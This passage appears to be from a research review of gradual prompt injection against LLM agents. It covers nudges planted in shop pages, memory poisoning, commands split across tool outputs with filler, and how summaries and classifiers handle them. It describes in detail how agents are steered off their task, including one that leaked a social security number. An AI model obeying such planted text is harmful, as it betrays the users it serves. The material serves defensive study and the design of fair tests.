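None of these studies directly tests whether later drift comes from the record of the agent's earlier actions or from the nudges themselves. To test this, researchers could take runs in which nudges had changed some early actions and continue each run twice, once with the nudges deleted and the changed actions kept, and once with the nudges kept and the changed actions replaced by those from a baseline run. If most of the later drift persisted only in the first version, the record of earlier actions would be its main cause.

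An attacker might be able to make a stronger model drift by nudging only a cheaper one. Some products could have the cheaper model browse and then pass its work to the stronger one for the final decision, which would recreate the takeover experiment outside the laboratory. How much drift the stronger model inherited would probably depend on whether it received the full record or only a short list of findings.

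## Experiments that plant nudges in web pages, tool outputs and memory

The takeover experiments began with a record that had already drifted, so they couldn't show whether outside text would push an agent off course. Jiang and colleagues tested this with AgentLAB, a benchmark they released in February 2026. Its 644 test cases cover 28 simulated environments and five kinds of multi-step attack. A malicious user manipulates the agent in two of them, while in the other three the attacker can only change what the agent reads as it works for someone else. Objective drifting, one of those three, closely resembles the gradual injection in the kettle example.

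### AgentLAB's shopping test

The agent works in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Its system prompt tells it to aim for cost-effectiveness and to prefer lower-priced products that meet the user's requirements. The attacker can't change the system prompt but can add text to search results and product pages over up to 15 turns.

GPT-5.1 plans how to shift the agent's objective, and a small version of Qwen 3 without its safety training writes the text. Some of the nudges promote quality, brands or premium features, much as ordinary advertising does. Others go further:

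- some pose as an updated preference from the user;
- some cite an organisation's purchasing policy;
- some redescribe the task as a search for quality;
- some openly countermand the instruction to be frugal.

A passage that openly countermands the instruction is a blunt injection, even among subtler ones. It also conflicts with Jiang and colleagues' threat model for this attack, which rules out explicit commands. They don't report success rates for each kind of text, so such passages may account for most of the successes or hardly any. The results therefore can't show that subtle nudges are enough by themselves.

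With no added defences, the attack succeeded at these rates:

| Model | Success rate of objective drifting |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% |

GPT-5.1 is much more capable than GPT-4o but did only slightly better, so general ability doesn't seem to protect an agent from this attack. Developers have since released newer models.

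The test may have included only 19 cases, since the rates for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exactly match 14, 3 and 1 successes out of 19. This is only an inference, because Jiang and colleagues don't state how many of the 644 cases belong to objective drifting. If it is right, Claude's 5.3% represents a single purchase, and the difference between Claude and Gemini means very little. GPT-5.1's rate would still be too far above theirs to be due to chance.

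It is also unclear what counted as a successful attack. A GPT-5.1 judge decides whether the attack has redirected the agent's objective, and the researchers compare the agent's purchases with a clean baseline, but they don't say how much more the agent has to spend. They report that agents in a clean shop were almost perfectly frugal but give no baseline for each model, so a model that already overspent slightly would look more vulnerable than it was. They also checked that GPT-5.1 consistently refused to carry out the benchmark's malicious tasks, but it is hard to see why it would refuse to buy a more expensive T-shirt.

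### From $13.71 to $49.99

In the paper's worked example, the user wants a quick-drying, short-sleeved men's T-shirt in a particular colour and a very large size for under $70. In the baseline run, the agent searches, sees prices from $13.71 to $59.99 and buys the cheapest shirt. In the attacked run, the search and price range are the same, but the results contain three nudges and the page of a $49.99 shirt contains four more. The agent buys that shirt for 3.6 times what it paid in the baseline run.

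Its frugality score falls from 1.0 to 0.22. Jiang and colleagues don't give the formula for this score. Both values fit

$$F = \frac{p_{\max} - p}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}},$$

where $p$ is the price the agent paid and $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest prices it saw. For the attacked run, this gives (59.99 − 49.99) / (59.99 − 13.71) = 10.00 / 46.28, or 0.22. A simpler candidate, the lowest price divided by the price paid, would give 0.27.

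If the inferred formula is right, the score depends heavily on the most expensive product the agent sees. If the agent had also seen a $200 shirt, the same purchase would have scored 0.81. The researchers also measured the average purchase price, which is easier to interpret. They describe the attack as shifting purchases towards products two to three times as expensive.

The example isn't very gradual, because the agent meets all seven nudges in one set of search results and on one product page before it buys. The example doesn't show that the seventh nudge added anything to the first six. Seven nudges also give the attacker seven chances for one to work alone, which would raise the success rate without any accumulation. Jiang and colleagues plotted success against the number of attack turns for two other attacks but not for objective drifting. Their comparison with a single planted command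 also concerns a different attack.

The agent also stayed within the user's $70 budget when it bought the $49.99 shirt, so it broke only the system prompt's preference for lower prices. One nudge claimed that premium products last three times as long, and a shopper who cares about cost-effectiveness could reasonably consider durability. But even if the claim were true, the shirt would cost $16.66 for each $13.71 shirt it replaced, so it was a poor purchase unless the agent was no longer trying to keep costs down.

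### Why GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed places

In Menon and colleagues' takeover experiments, GPT-5.1 was the only model that recovered from another model's drift every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to recover fully in all three. In AgentLAB's shop, however, nudges moved GPT-5.1 in 73.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 5.3%. Only these two models clearly appear in both studies. Other model families appear in both, but in different versions or sizes.

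Obedience to the system prompt can't explain the reversal, because GPT-5.1 obeyed it more than Claude did in Menon and colleagues' tests. Some of AgentLAB's nudges are written as if they came from the user. If both models had believed this, Claude should have been the one to give in. More likely, Claude noticed that the text didn't come from the user.

AgentLAB's results on task injection, an attack in which planted passages lead the agent step by step from its own task to an unrelated one, support this. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the user asks for the contents of a web page. The page sends the agent to a colleague's inbox to look for made-up reference codes, and a planted message there describes a false policy. A second page then reports a false error that can supposedly be fixed by inviting someone to the company's chat workspace and then removing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5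 never completed the attacker's task in these tests. It seems to resist instructions in tool outputs whether they are subtle or not.

GPT-5.1 completed the attacker's task in 21.5% of the task injection cases, compared with 73.7% for objective drifting. A model can therefore reject most unrelated tasks injected through tool outputs and still give too much weight to biased evidence about its own task. One possible reason is that a claim about a shirt's quality is relevant to buying one, whereas an invitation to a chat workspace has nothing to do with reading a web page.

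The wording of the goal may also have hurt GPT-5.1's results, since "cost-effectiveness" is much more open to interpretation than the strict goal statement in the trading simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5's resistance in the shop may not extend to other tasks or other Claude models, since Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted in Saebo and colleagues' coding experiment.

The choice of attacking models may also have biased the results. GPT-5.1 planned the attacks, and a Qwen 3 model wrote them. GPT-5.1 may be unusually susceptible to strategies planned by a copy of itself, and the most vulnerable agent was another Qwen 3 model. Jiang and colleagues didn't check for this bias by repeating the test with a different planner or writer.

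The location of the misleading text is the most likely explanation for Claude's side of the reversal. The text was in tool outputs in the shop, but in the takeovers it looked like Claude's own earlier messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be good at resisting misleading text from outside but much worse at resisting text that seems to belong to its own history. The takeovers were also harder, since Claude had to sell shares that another model had bought, while the shopping agent only had to choose correctly once. If location matters most, Claude should become more vulnerable when planted text reaches it in a more trusted form.

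### Memories that the attacker wrote

AgentLAB's memory poisoning test comes close to checking this. Many agents keep a memory between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. Software picks out facts from each session, stores them and adds the relevant ones to the context of later sessions.

In the first phase of the attack, the agent reads short statements planted in emails, code comments or product descriptions. Each describes a supposed habit of the user, and the memory software stores it as a real preference. In a later session, the agent receives a risky request that it would normally refuse, but the stored statements make the request look routine. In one example, three planted statements suggest that the user often automates uploads and keeps private files in a separate place. The user then asks the agent to post every line of a text file on social media, and the agent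 posts them all, including a social security number.

The attack succeeded in 38.8% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 5.3% for objective drifting. Gemini 3 Flash, which had also resisted most of the nudges in the shop, had the highest rate, at 67.3%. GPT-4o followed at 63.3%, GPT-5.1 at 51.3%, Qwen 3 at 48.0% and Llama 3.1 at 34.6%.

Claude's result is consistent with it trusting text more once the text is no longer labeled as coming from outside. A planted sentence arrives in an email and is later retrieved from memory as information about the user. But the two tests also involve very different requests. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often each model carried out the same risky requests with a clean memory, and Gemini might have carried out some of them even then. The attack also differs from goal drift, because it removes a reason for caution while the agent does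 what the user asked, and doesn't give the agent a new objective.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes "sleeper" memories, which outside content plants in one session and which affect the assistant after that content is gone. General-purpose planted texts could make commercial assistants (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) store invented facts about the user. These false memories could influence later behaviour when they became relevant, especially in agents, where a retrieved memory can affect which tools the model uses.

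### What a planted memory has to survive

A passage in the context of a single run remains in the model's input at every later step. Influencing the model through a planted memory is harder because it takes several stages. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides the process into writing, retrieval and use. The memory software has to store the planted information, often after shortening or rewriting it. Later, the retrieval software has to rank it highly enough for the user's new request, and the model has to act on it.

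An invented example shows how these stages combine. If a planted statement has a 60% chance of surviving each stage, it has a 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 chance of changing what the agent does, or about 22%. Now suppose the attacker plants seven such statements and their chances are independent. The probability that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.216)^7 \approx 0.82.$$

In this example, the attacker gains a great deal from planting many statements, even though no statement strengthens another. In practice, the statements' chances of surviving are unlikely to be independent, because memory software that discards one suspicious preference will probably discard similar ones. But the example shows why a higher success rate with more nudges doesn't prove that small influences add up. To test whether they do, an experimenter would have to check whether several surviving statements move the agent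 further than one does.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) offers a way to follow the effect over time. The agent completes a series of tasks, one per session. Before session $t$, the memory system selects the text

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $M_{t-1}$ is the memory left by the previous session, $x_t$ is the user's new request and $\rho$ is the retrieval method. The attacker controls the content that one tool call returns and can't alter any later tool results. The benchmark then checks session by session whether the agent carries out the attacker's objective.

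This design separates the lasting effect of one planted passage from the effect of planting more. If the agent pursues the attacker's objective more often in later sessions, the agent and its memory must have caused the increase, because the attacker added nothing after the first passage. This could happen if the agent acts on a false preference and the software then stores that action as further evidence of the preference. However, a planted memory about kettles will probably stay unused while the user asks about train times.

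OWASP's threat catalogue describes more gradual versions. In one scenario, an attacker repeatedly reinforces a false pricing rule in a travel agent's memory until the agent books charter flights as if they were free. In another, an attacker slowly alters a security system's memory until it treats malicious activity as normal. Neither scenario comes with test results, and both assume that the attacker can reach the same memory repeatedly. A stranger who controls one web page usually doesn't have that access, though a regular correspondent or a customer with an account might.

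### A calendar invitation that repeats every day

An attacker could influence an agent repeatedly by planting a single recurring event. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, OWASP's (2025) list of the most serious risks to agents, lists ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack", first. *OWASP ASI01*, a guide by Galileo, which sells AI monitoring tools, includes a variant called "goal-lock drift via scheduled prompts". In this variant, a malicious calendar invitation or another scheduled trigger slightly changes the agent's priorities each time it recurs, while the agent's actions always stay within its declared policies.

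Whether such an agent drifts further each day depends on what it carries over. In the illustrative model from earlier, one nudge shifts the agent by 0.12. If the agent starts every morning with an empty context and no memory, the calendar entry shifts it by the same 0.12 each day. If 80% of the previous day's shift survives in its notes or memory, the shift climbs towards 0.6. The calendar entry alone therefore produces a steady bias, and the agent drifts only if it also stores some of the earlier shift.

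A steady bias can still be costly. An agent that wrongly approves one extra invoice a week will have approved about fifty by the end of the year, although its priorities are no more distorted in December than in January. A check for week-to-week changes would find nothing after the first week.

OWASP's material contains no experimental evidence for this variant. Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, illustrates ASI01 with a single malicious email in his presentation *Agentic Security*. He mentions repeated injections and behavioural drift under a different entry, ASI10 ("Rogue Agents"), as possible reasons for an agent to depart from its purpose. But his example for that entry is a coding agent that invented a maintenance task and deleted a company's production database, with no attacker involved.

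### Nudges that pass into a summary

Within one long run, planted text can also persist after its source has left the context if the compaction summary includes it. Compaction typically starts when the context is 90% to 95% full (*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026), and the agent then continues in a fresh context. Products differ in how they prompt for the summary and in what they keep unchanged, such as the latest exchanges or the files in use.

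Suppose the kettle-buying agent has read twenty pages that praise one brand's reliability. Its summary might record that several pages praised the brand, or it might list "choose a reliable brand" among the requirements, which turns a seller's claim into a rule. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines this kind of error, where a summary contains a policy that the earlier record doesn't support. After the reset, the agent receives the summary with a note saying that it wrote the text itself. Unlike the original sales copy, the false rule then looks like a requirement and comes from a source the agent has reason to trust.

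The study's method would be useful for research on nudges. The researchers replace a chosen sentence in the summary with neutral filler, which removes the sentence's content but keeps the summary's length and layout about the same. If they did this with a sentence that came from a nudge, and the agent went back to choosing the cheapest kettle, they would know that the sentence had caused the drift to persist after the reset. They also vary the request for a summary. One version has separate headings for rules, findings and approvals and asks only for facts the agent saw, while another just asks for a short note.

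A summary can also omit the user's own conditions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studies side constraints, the extra conditions that users attach to a task. It compares a general summarising prompt from Anthropic with a prompt from another tool, Pi, that reserves a section for constraints and preferences. It also tests a version of Anthropic's prompt that adds an instruction to preserve every side constraint. A reserved section could help keep "cheapest" in the summary, but the model might equally put a planted preference there.

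*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) studies what happens to permissions when an agent's context is summarised. It uses summarising prompts from real products, including eight variants from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and one from Google's Gemini CLI. Because the prompts vary even within a single product, the same nudge might survive summarisation for one user and disappear for another.

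The user's exact request normally stays in the context for the whole run, which helps the defender. Summaries weaken this advantage, because once the request and the nudges both survive only as paraphrases, the agent has less basis for preferring the request. AgentLAB's instruction to be frugal would be safer than most, because it is in the system prompt, which software normally restores after a reset. A condition that the user added halfway through a conversation would not be restored this way.

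### Other staged attacks and real incidents

Further work on staged injection appeared in the second half of 2026. *ECLIPSE* (2026) develops a self-improving attack designed to go unnoticed by agents on long tasks. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) is mainly about auditing, but its way of building attacked runs is useful because it gives each attack a natural baseline, which most injection tests lack. It starts from a complete benign run by the same agent and designs a staged attack around it that lets the user's task continue. The collection keeps only attacks that reach their target, so it can't show how often staged injection works. It is better suited to testing whether an auditor can tell a successful attack from normal work.

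Indirect prompt injection itself now occurs outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studies how common it is on the web, which techniques attackers use and what they want. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports web-based injections that the team observed in real use.

The best-known cases against named products don't depend on a series of small steps. Sotiropoulos illustrates goal hijacking with EchoLeak, in which one email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot send earlier messages and attachments to an outsider when the user asked for a summary of the thread. He also describes an attack on Gemini's long-term memory, in which planted text kept causing wrong answers and attacker-influenced behaviour weeks later.

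No publicly documented attack appears to have used many small nudges to move a working agent off its task. Such an attack would be hard to recognise. A victim whose emails leak has something to investigate, but the owner of an agent that overpays by $36 for a T-shirt may never question the purchase, and the text that persuaded the agent may look like ordinary advertising.

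## Testing whether gradual injection beats a blunt one

The most direct evidence that gradual injection works better than a blunt command comes from AgentLAB. Against GPT-4o, a single planted command succeeded in 62.5% of cases and a longer attack in 79.9%. Against GPT-5.1, the rates were 2.08% and 21.5%. Neither attack ever succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jiang and colleagues conclude that gradually diverting an agent is more effective than direct injection. But the two attacks differ in so many ways that we can't tell whether gradualness caused the higher success rates.

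### What AgentLAB compared

The blunt attack is a standard message from AgentDojo that tells the agent to put the attacker's task ahead of the user's. The long attack is task injection, not objective drifting, and it leads the agent step by step to an unrelated task. Jiang and colleagues never compared objective drifting with a single command or a single nudge, so one well-placed sentence might have worked as well as all the nudges placed in the shop.

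Even as a test of task injection, the comparison changes several things at once. GPT-5.1 wrote the long attack's passages for each pair of tasks, while the blunt message was a template published in 2024, so developers had time to train models against it. GPT-5.1 also saw the agent's actions and reasoning, had up to five rounds to find text that worked, and reused examples from earlier successes.

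Tailoring an attack to the target model can by itself have a larger effect than any gap in the AgentLAB comparison. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. According to CAISI's *Technical Blog* (2025), the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that testers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used during development.

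The wording of a command also matters. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, commands with the same aims succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 25% of runs when the wording was neutral, 60% when it claimed authority and 75% when it gave the agent a new role. Each wording had only 20 runs, so chance may explain part of the spread. Still, a gradual attack could look better than a blunt one just because the blunt command was poorly worded.

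Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of attack turns against GPT-4o and Qwen 3. The success rate of task injection against GPT-4o rose from 0% with no turns to about 80% with five. Against Qwen 3, it levelled off at about 90% by the third turn. Extra rounds of rewriting brought smaller gains, so the team concludes that turns matter more than rewriting. But an attack with no turns can't succeed, and task injection needs several turns to get from the user's task to the attacker's, so a limit of one or two turns may cut the attack off before its last step.

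### Five tries instead of one

An attack that gets five tries will usually succeed more often than one that gets a single try, even if its text is no better. As in the planted-memory example, $K$ independent tries that each succeed with probability $p$ produce at least one success with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

The table applies this formula to AgentLAB's blunt attack, with $K = 5$ to match the five rounds of the long one.

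| Model | Blunt, one try | Blunt, five independent tries (calculated) | Long attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 81.9% | over 99.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 97.1% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 92.9% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.08% | 10.0% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only GPT-5.1 was more vulnerable to the long attack than the formula predicts it would be to five blunt tries. But the formula overestimates how often five blunt tries would succeed, because an agent may nearly always obey a command in one case and never obey it in another. If GPT-4o always obeyed in 62.5% of cases and never in the rest, five tries would succeed no more often than one. The true success rate of five blunt tries against GPT-4o lies between 62.5% and 99.3%, so the long attack's 79.9% could be higher or lower.

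CAISI found that five kinds of attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 57% of the time on average with one try each, and 80% of the time with 25 tries. Repetition helped less than it would have if the tries were independent, because at least one of 25 independent tries with a 57% chance each would almost always succeed.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles this by giving each request its own success probability. It draws these probabilities from a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The probability of at least one success in $K$ tries is then

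$$1-\prod_{i=0}^{K-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}.$$

For example, the invented parameters $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$ give an average success rate of 62.5%, with many cases close to 0% or 100%. At least one of five tries would then succeed 82.7% of the time, slightly more often than the long attack on GPT-4o.

For GPT-5.1, repetition is a less likely explanation. Five repeats of the blunt command should succeed in at most about 10% of cases, less than half the gradual attack's 21.5%, because differences in vulnerability between cases can only lower the success rate from repetition. But the blunt attack's 2.08% rate is uncertain. The rates in this comparison all match whole numbers out of 144 cases, so 2.08% would be three successes, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 5.9%. At 5.9%, five independent tries would succeed 26% of the time. Repetition could therefore explain the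 whole gap, but only if the blunt attack's true success rate were near the top of that interval and the cases were about equally vulnerable.

With feedback, five tries can also work better than five repeats, because the attacker can change whatever failed. It is unclear how much AgentLAB's attacker benefited from feedback. Jiang and colleagues describe a model that refines the text after each failure, but with the settings they report, their pseudocode generates new text at the start of every round and never runs the refined version. If the real program does the same, the long attack is closer to five separate tries.

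### Repeated sampling in jailbreak research

Jailbreak researchers have run into the same problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object to comparing one attack's best result out of many tries with another attack's only try. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88%, though a different judge scored the replies. Some of the requests weren't really harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, so the 83% is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is, but it shows how much of a jailbreak's apparent success can come from repeating the request. They recommend requiring new attacks measured over many tries to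 beat repeated sampling of the plain request.

*AutoAdv* (2025) shows why this control matters for multi-turn attacks. It reports success rates of 35% for a single turn and 86% over five turns, and attributes the improvement to gradual steering and feedback from earlier replies. Five independent single-turn tries at 35% each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Real tries would probably do worse, but an experiment would have to run them to measure how much the conversation added.

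Some multi-turn methods depend on many exchanges and retries much more than others. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods with up to 50 exchanges, then with at most ten exchanges and fewer retries. Against GPT-5, Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9%. Crescendo's stayed at about 24%, so its success is less likely to come mainly from retries. The benchmark includes no single-turn attacks, so it can't show that a conversation works better than a single message.

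Other studies compare single-turn and multi-turn attacks directly, with conflicting results. *M2S* took conversations in which people had jailbroken models and condensed each into a single prompt. These prompts succeeded up to 17.5 percentage points more often than the original conversations. *MultiBreak* (2026) gave single-turn and multi-turn attacks one attempt each at the same harmful aims, and the multi-turn attacks did better, especially the longer ones. However, it grouped the conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, so they may have been selected partly because they had already worked. A separate system wrote the single-turn prompts, and that system may have been a weaker attacker.

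### Splitting a command in two

The closest existing experiment to a fair comparison of one planted passage with several is by Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*. Their agents worked with email, GitHub or Slack, and the attacker wanted them to leak data, delete it or damage someone's reputation. The attacker planted either a complete command or a command split into two pieces that the agent had to put together. An automated search improved both versions, with the same feedback and the same limit of 129 practice runs. The researchers tested each version with and without 8,000 tokens of filler text, and averaged the success rates over four models:

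| | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Complete command | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Split command | 0% | 75.3% |

Splitting the command or adding filler alone did not help the attacker, but doing both helped a great deal. Testing each only on its own would not have shown this. The table covers the four models on which the split attack had shown the largest gains, so it overstates the attack's typical advantage. Across all seven models, the split command with filler succeeded 61.4% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the complete command without filler.

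This result doesn't show that nudges accumulate. A nudge is supposed to shift the agent a little on its own, while half a command may do nothing until the agent finds the other half. Both halves were also in the same tool output. When Lee and colleagues put them in separate outputs, the attack succeeded 47.6% of the time with 16,000 tokens of filler. But they also changed other parts of the attack and didn't test a complete command under the same conditions.

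Their results for complete commands help explain the low success rate against GPT-5.1 in AgentLAB. After the automated search, a single explicit command with no filler succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 46.9% of cases, compared with 2.08% for AgentLAB's standard message and 21.5% for its long attack. The tasks were different, and the search used 129 practice runs rather than five, but GPT-5.1 is still much less resistant to blunt commands than the 2.08% suggests. A blunt attack with the same advantages as AgentLAB's long attack might have matched it.

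### The conditions of a fair test

An assessor could use the kettle shop for a better test. Suppose the agent reads a fixed set of pages and the attacker can write in eight places on them. The aim is the same throughout, to sell one expensive brand. Each run uses one of five conditions:

| Condition | Text in the eight places |
|---|---|
| No injection | neutral product copy |
| One blunt | one open command to buy the brand, seven neutral passages |
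| Repeated blunt | eight open commands in different words |
| One mild | one nudge, seven neutral passages |
| Many mild | eight nudges |

Every passage should be about the same length, so the agent reads the same amount of text in every condition. A sixth condition, with all eight nudges on one page, would show whether spreading them out matters.

The assessor should also put equal effort into developing the blunt and mild attacks. The same model could write both, with the same feedback and the same number of practice runs on one set of shopping tasks. The assessor would then stop changing the texts and test them on new tasks. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) takes a similar approach when comparing jailbreak methods. It allows multi-turn methods one attempt of at most five turns, and adjusts single-turn methods so that they call the target model about as often.

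To measure what a persistent attacker could achieve, the assessor can allow repeated tries in every condition and plot success against the number of tries, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) recommends. In that paper, changing the number and arrangement of tries reversed the ranking of two jailbreaks on a small model. One jailbreak led by 64% to 32% under the first setup and trailed by 16% to 66% under the second. The tries must also differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that many samples mean little when the attack text and the model's replies are both fixed, because the attacker is then repeating the same try.

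The order of the passages should vary at random between runs, and the assessor should record which ones the agent read, since it may finish before reaching the later ones. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* reports that moving a command from the first tool output to the second cut its success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 60% to 20%. But in 13 of the 20 runs with the later position, the agent finished before reaching the command. It obeyed in four of the seven runs where it did read the command, not far below the 12 out of 18 for the first position. The main result should still include every run, not only those in which the agent read everything, because an agent that keeps browsing may be less decided to begin with.

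To follow drift through a run, the assessor can copy the agent's context after each page, make the copy choose a kettle immediately, and then discard the copy, leaving the original run undisturbed. Using several copies at each step would let the assessor estimate the probability that the agent buys the attacker's brand. This measures the agent's choices directly, which is more reliable than asking the agent about its goal.

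A program can read the choice from the order, so the test needs no language model as a judge. Judges' mistakes matter more when attackers get many tries. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes, it has a 9.6% chance of reporting at least one success in five independent failed tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each unaltered harmful request 100 times. A check for refusal phrases counted at least one success for every request, but a model that judged the content of the replies counted one for only half of the requests.

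The test also needs far more runs than most of the experiments so far. With 20 runs per wording, even the gap between 25% and 60% in the tone experiment narrowly missed statistical significance. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 40% requires about 360 independent runs per condition. Repeated runs of one shopping task tend to resemble each other, so the assessor needs many tasks as well as many random seeds, and the confidence intervals must account for the grouping by task. The blunt attack must also succeed in some runs and fail in others. If both attacks score 0%, as they did against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in AgentLAB, the assessor learns only that the agent resisted both.

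### What accumulation would look like

Eight nudges give the attacker eight separate chances, so the assessor has to work out how much drift those chances alone would produce and check whether the agent drifts more than that.

Let $b$ be the share of runs in which the agent buys the attacker's kettle with no injection, and $r$ the share with one nudge. One nudge then changes the outcome in a share $q$ of the runs that would otherwise have stayed on task:

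$$q = 1-\frac{1-r}{1-b}.$$

If $n$ equally strong nudges act separately, the expected share of runs that end with the attacker's kettle is

$$1-(1-b)(1-q)^n.$$

These numbers are invented. With 400 runs per condition, two agents each buy the attacker's kettle in 2% of runs without nudges and 5% of runs with one nudge, so $q$ is about 3.1%.

| Nudges | Expected from separate chances | Agent A | Agent B |
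|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% | 8% |
| 4 | 13% | 22% | 12% |
| 8 | 24% | 45% | 19% |

Agent A's results would be good evidence that the nudges reinforce each other. If the runs are independent, the confidence interval for its 45% is about 40% to 50%. The 24% expected if each nudge had a separate chance of working is also uncertain, because it depends on the measured effect of a single nudge. But even if the true rate with one nudge were 7.6%, the top of its confidence interval, separate chances would give only about 39% with the same baseline. Agent B's results can be explained without accumulation, but they don't rule it out, because the later nudges might mostly reach tasks on which no nudge would sway the agent.

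Real nudges differ in strength, so the assessor should test each one alone and multiply their separate chances of failure to get the chance that all of them fail. Using the average strength instead would make the expected success rate too low, and ordinary luck could then look like accumulation.

Even if nudges accumulate, gradual injection may not be the better attack. Suppose that, for both agents, the attacker's kettle sells in 12% of runs with one blunt command and 30% with eight. With eight nudges, it sells in 45% of runs for Agent A and 19% for Agent B, so gradual injection works better only against Agent A. An experiment that compared eight nudges with one command would make gradual injection look better against both. AgentLAB's comparison has this weakness because its long attack had several planted passages and several tries.

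The step-by-step scores are needed to tell whether an agent drifts gradually or switches all at once. If each run jumps from the cheapest kettle to the attacker's at a different page, the average over all runs rises smoothly even though no agent drifted. With gradual drift, the probability of buying the attacker's brand would climb within individual runs, and much of each increase would last through the neutral pages that followed. If eight nudges on one page worked as well as eight spread over the shop, the effect would come from the amount of persuasion rather than the slow pace.

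## Detecting a slow change of objective

In AgentLAB, a detector that examined one passage at a time did much better than it would have if the Salami theorem's assumptions held for nudges. Under those assumptions, it would miss the nudges because no single passage would look bad enough to flag. The detector was a classifier for malicious instructions that Jiang and colleagues ran on the tool outputs. It is a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a small language model that developers use to classify text. The table shows how often two of the attacks succeeded with and without the classifier.

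| Model | Objective drifting | With classifier | Memory poisoning | With classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 92.2% | 25.3% | 48.0% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 13.3% | 63.3% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 7.8% | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.4% | 19.8% | 34.6% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 15.8% | 67.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences built for one-step attacks are hard to adapt to many-step ones. The memory-poisoning results fit that conclusion, but the classifier prevented most of the objective drift in the four vulnerable models.

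### How subtle the nudges were

The classifier most likely did much better against objective drifting than against memory poisoning because many of the nudges weren't subtle. Some openly contradicted the instruction to be frugal and others were written as if they came from the user, and a classifier trained to find planted instructions should detect both. In the memory-poisoning attack, the attacker could use a planted statement only if a GPT-5.1 judge rated it inconspicuous enough. Jiang and colleagues mention no such check for objective drifting.

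The differences between models suggest the same thing. With the classifier, GPT-5.1's rate fell to about the level of Gemini's and Claude's without it. This could be because Gemini and Claude already ignored the obvious passages that the classifier removed for GPT-5.1. There are too few cases to be sure, though. The undefended rates also appear to be based on 19 cases, and GPT-5.1's 7.8% rate with the classifier isn't a possible share of 19, so its two rates may not cover the same cases.

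A weak classifier can also be more likely to catch at least one nudge when there are many. If it has an independent 30% chance of catching each nudge, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one of the seven in the T-shirt example. Catching one is enough only if the software then stops the run or withholds the whole page.

Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the classifier flagged honest pages, or how well agents shopped with it switched on. This is a serious gap because honest sellers also write that premium products last longer. If the software withheld every page that praised an expensive shirt, the agent would buy a cheap one and the attack would fail, but a user who wanted a better shirt wouldn't get one. Even if a classifier wrongly flags only 1% of honest pages, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one page in about a third of runs that visit forty honest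 pages.

### Auditing all the requests together

Zhang and colleagues proposed Cumulative Query Auditing as a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks. After each new user message, software joins all the user's messages so far into one text, without the model's replies, and asks a model whether the combined text is harmful. If the answer is yes, the system refuses. Otherwise, the model answers the latest message. In the tests, GPT-4o was both the model under attack and the judge, and the requests came from JailbreakBench.

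| Attack | Success without audit | Success with audit | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salami, fixed | 87% | 48% | 44.8% |
| Salami, adaptive | 91% | 65% | 28.6% |
| Crescendo | 64% | 38% | 40.6% |
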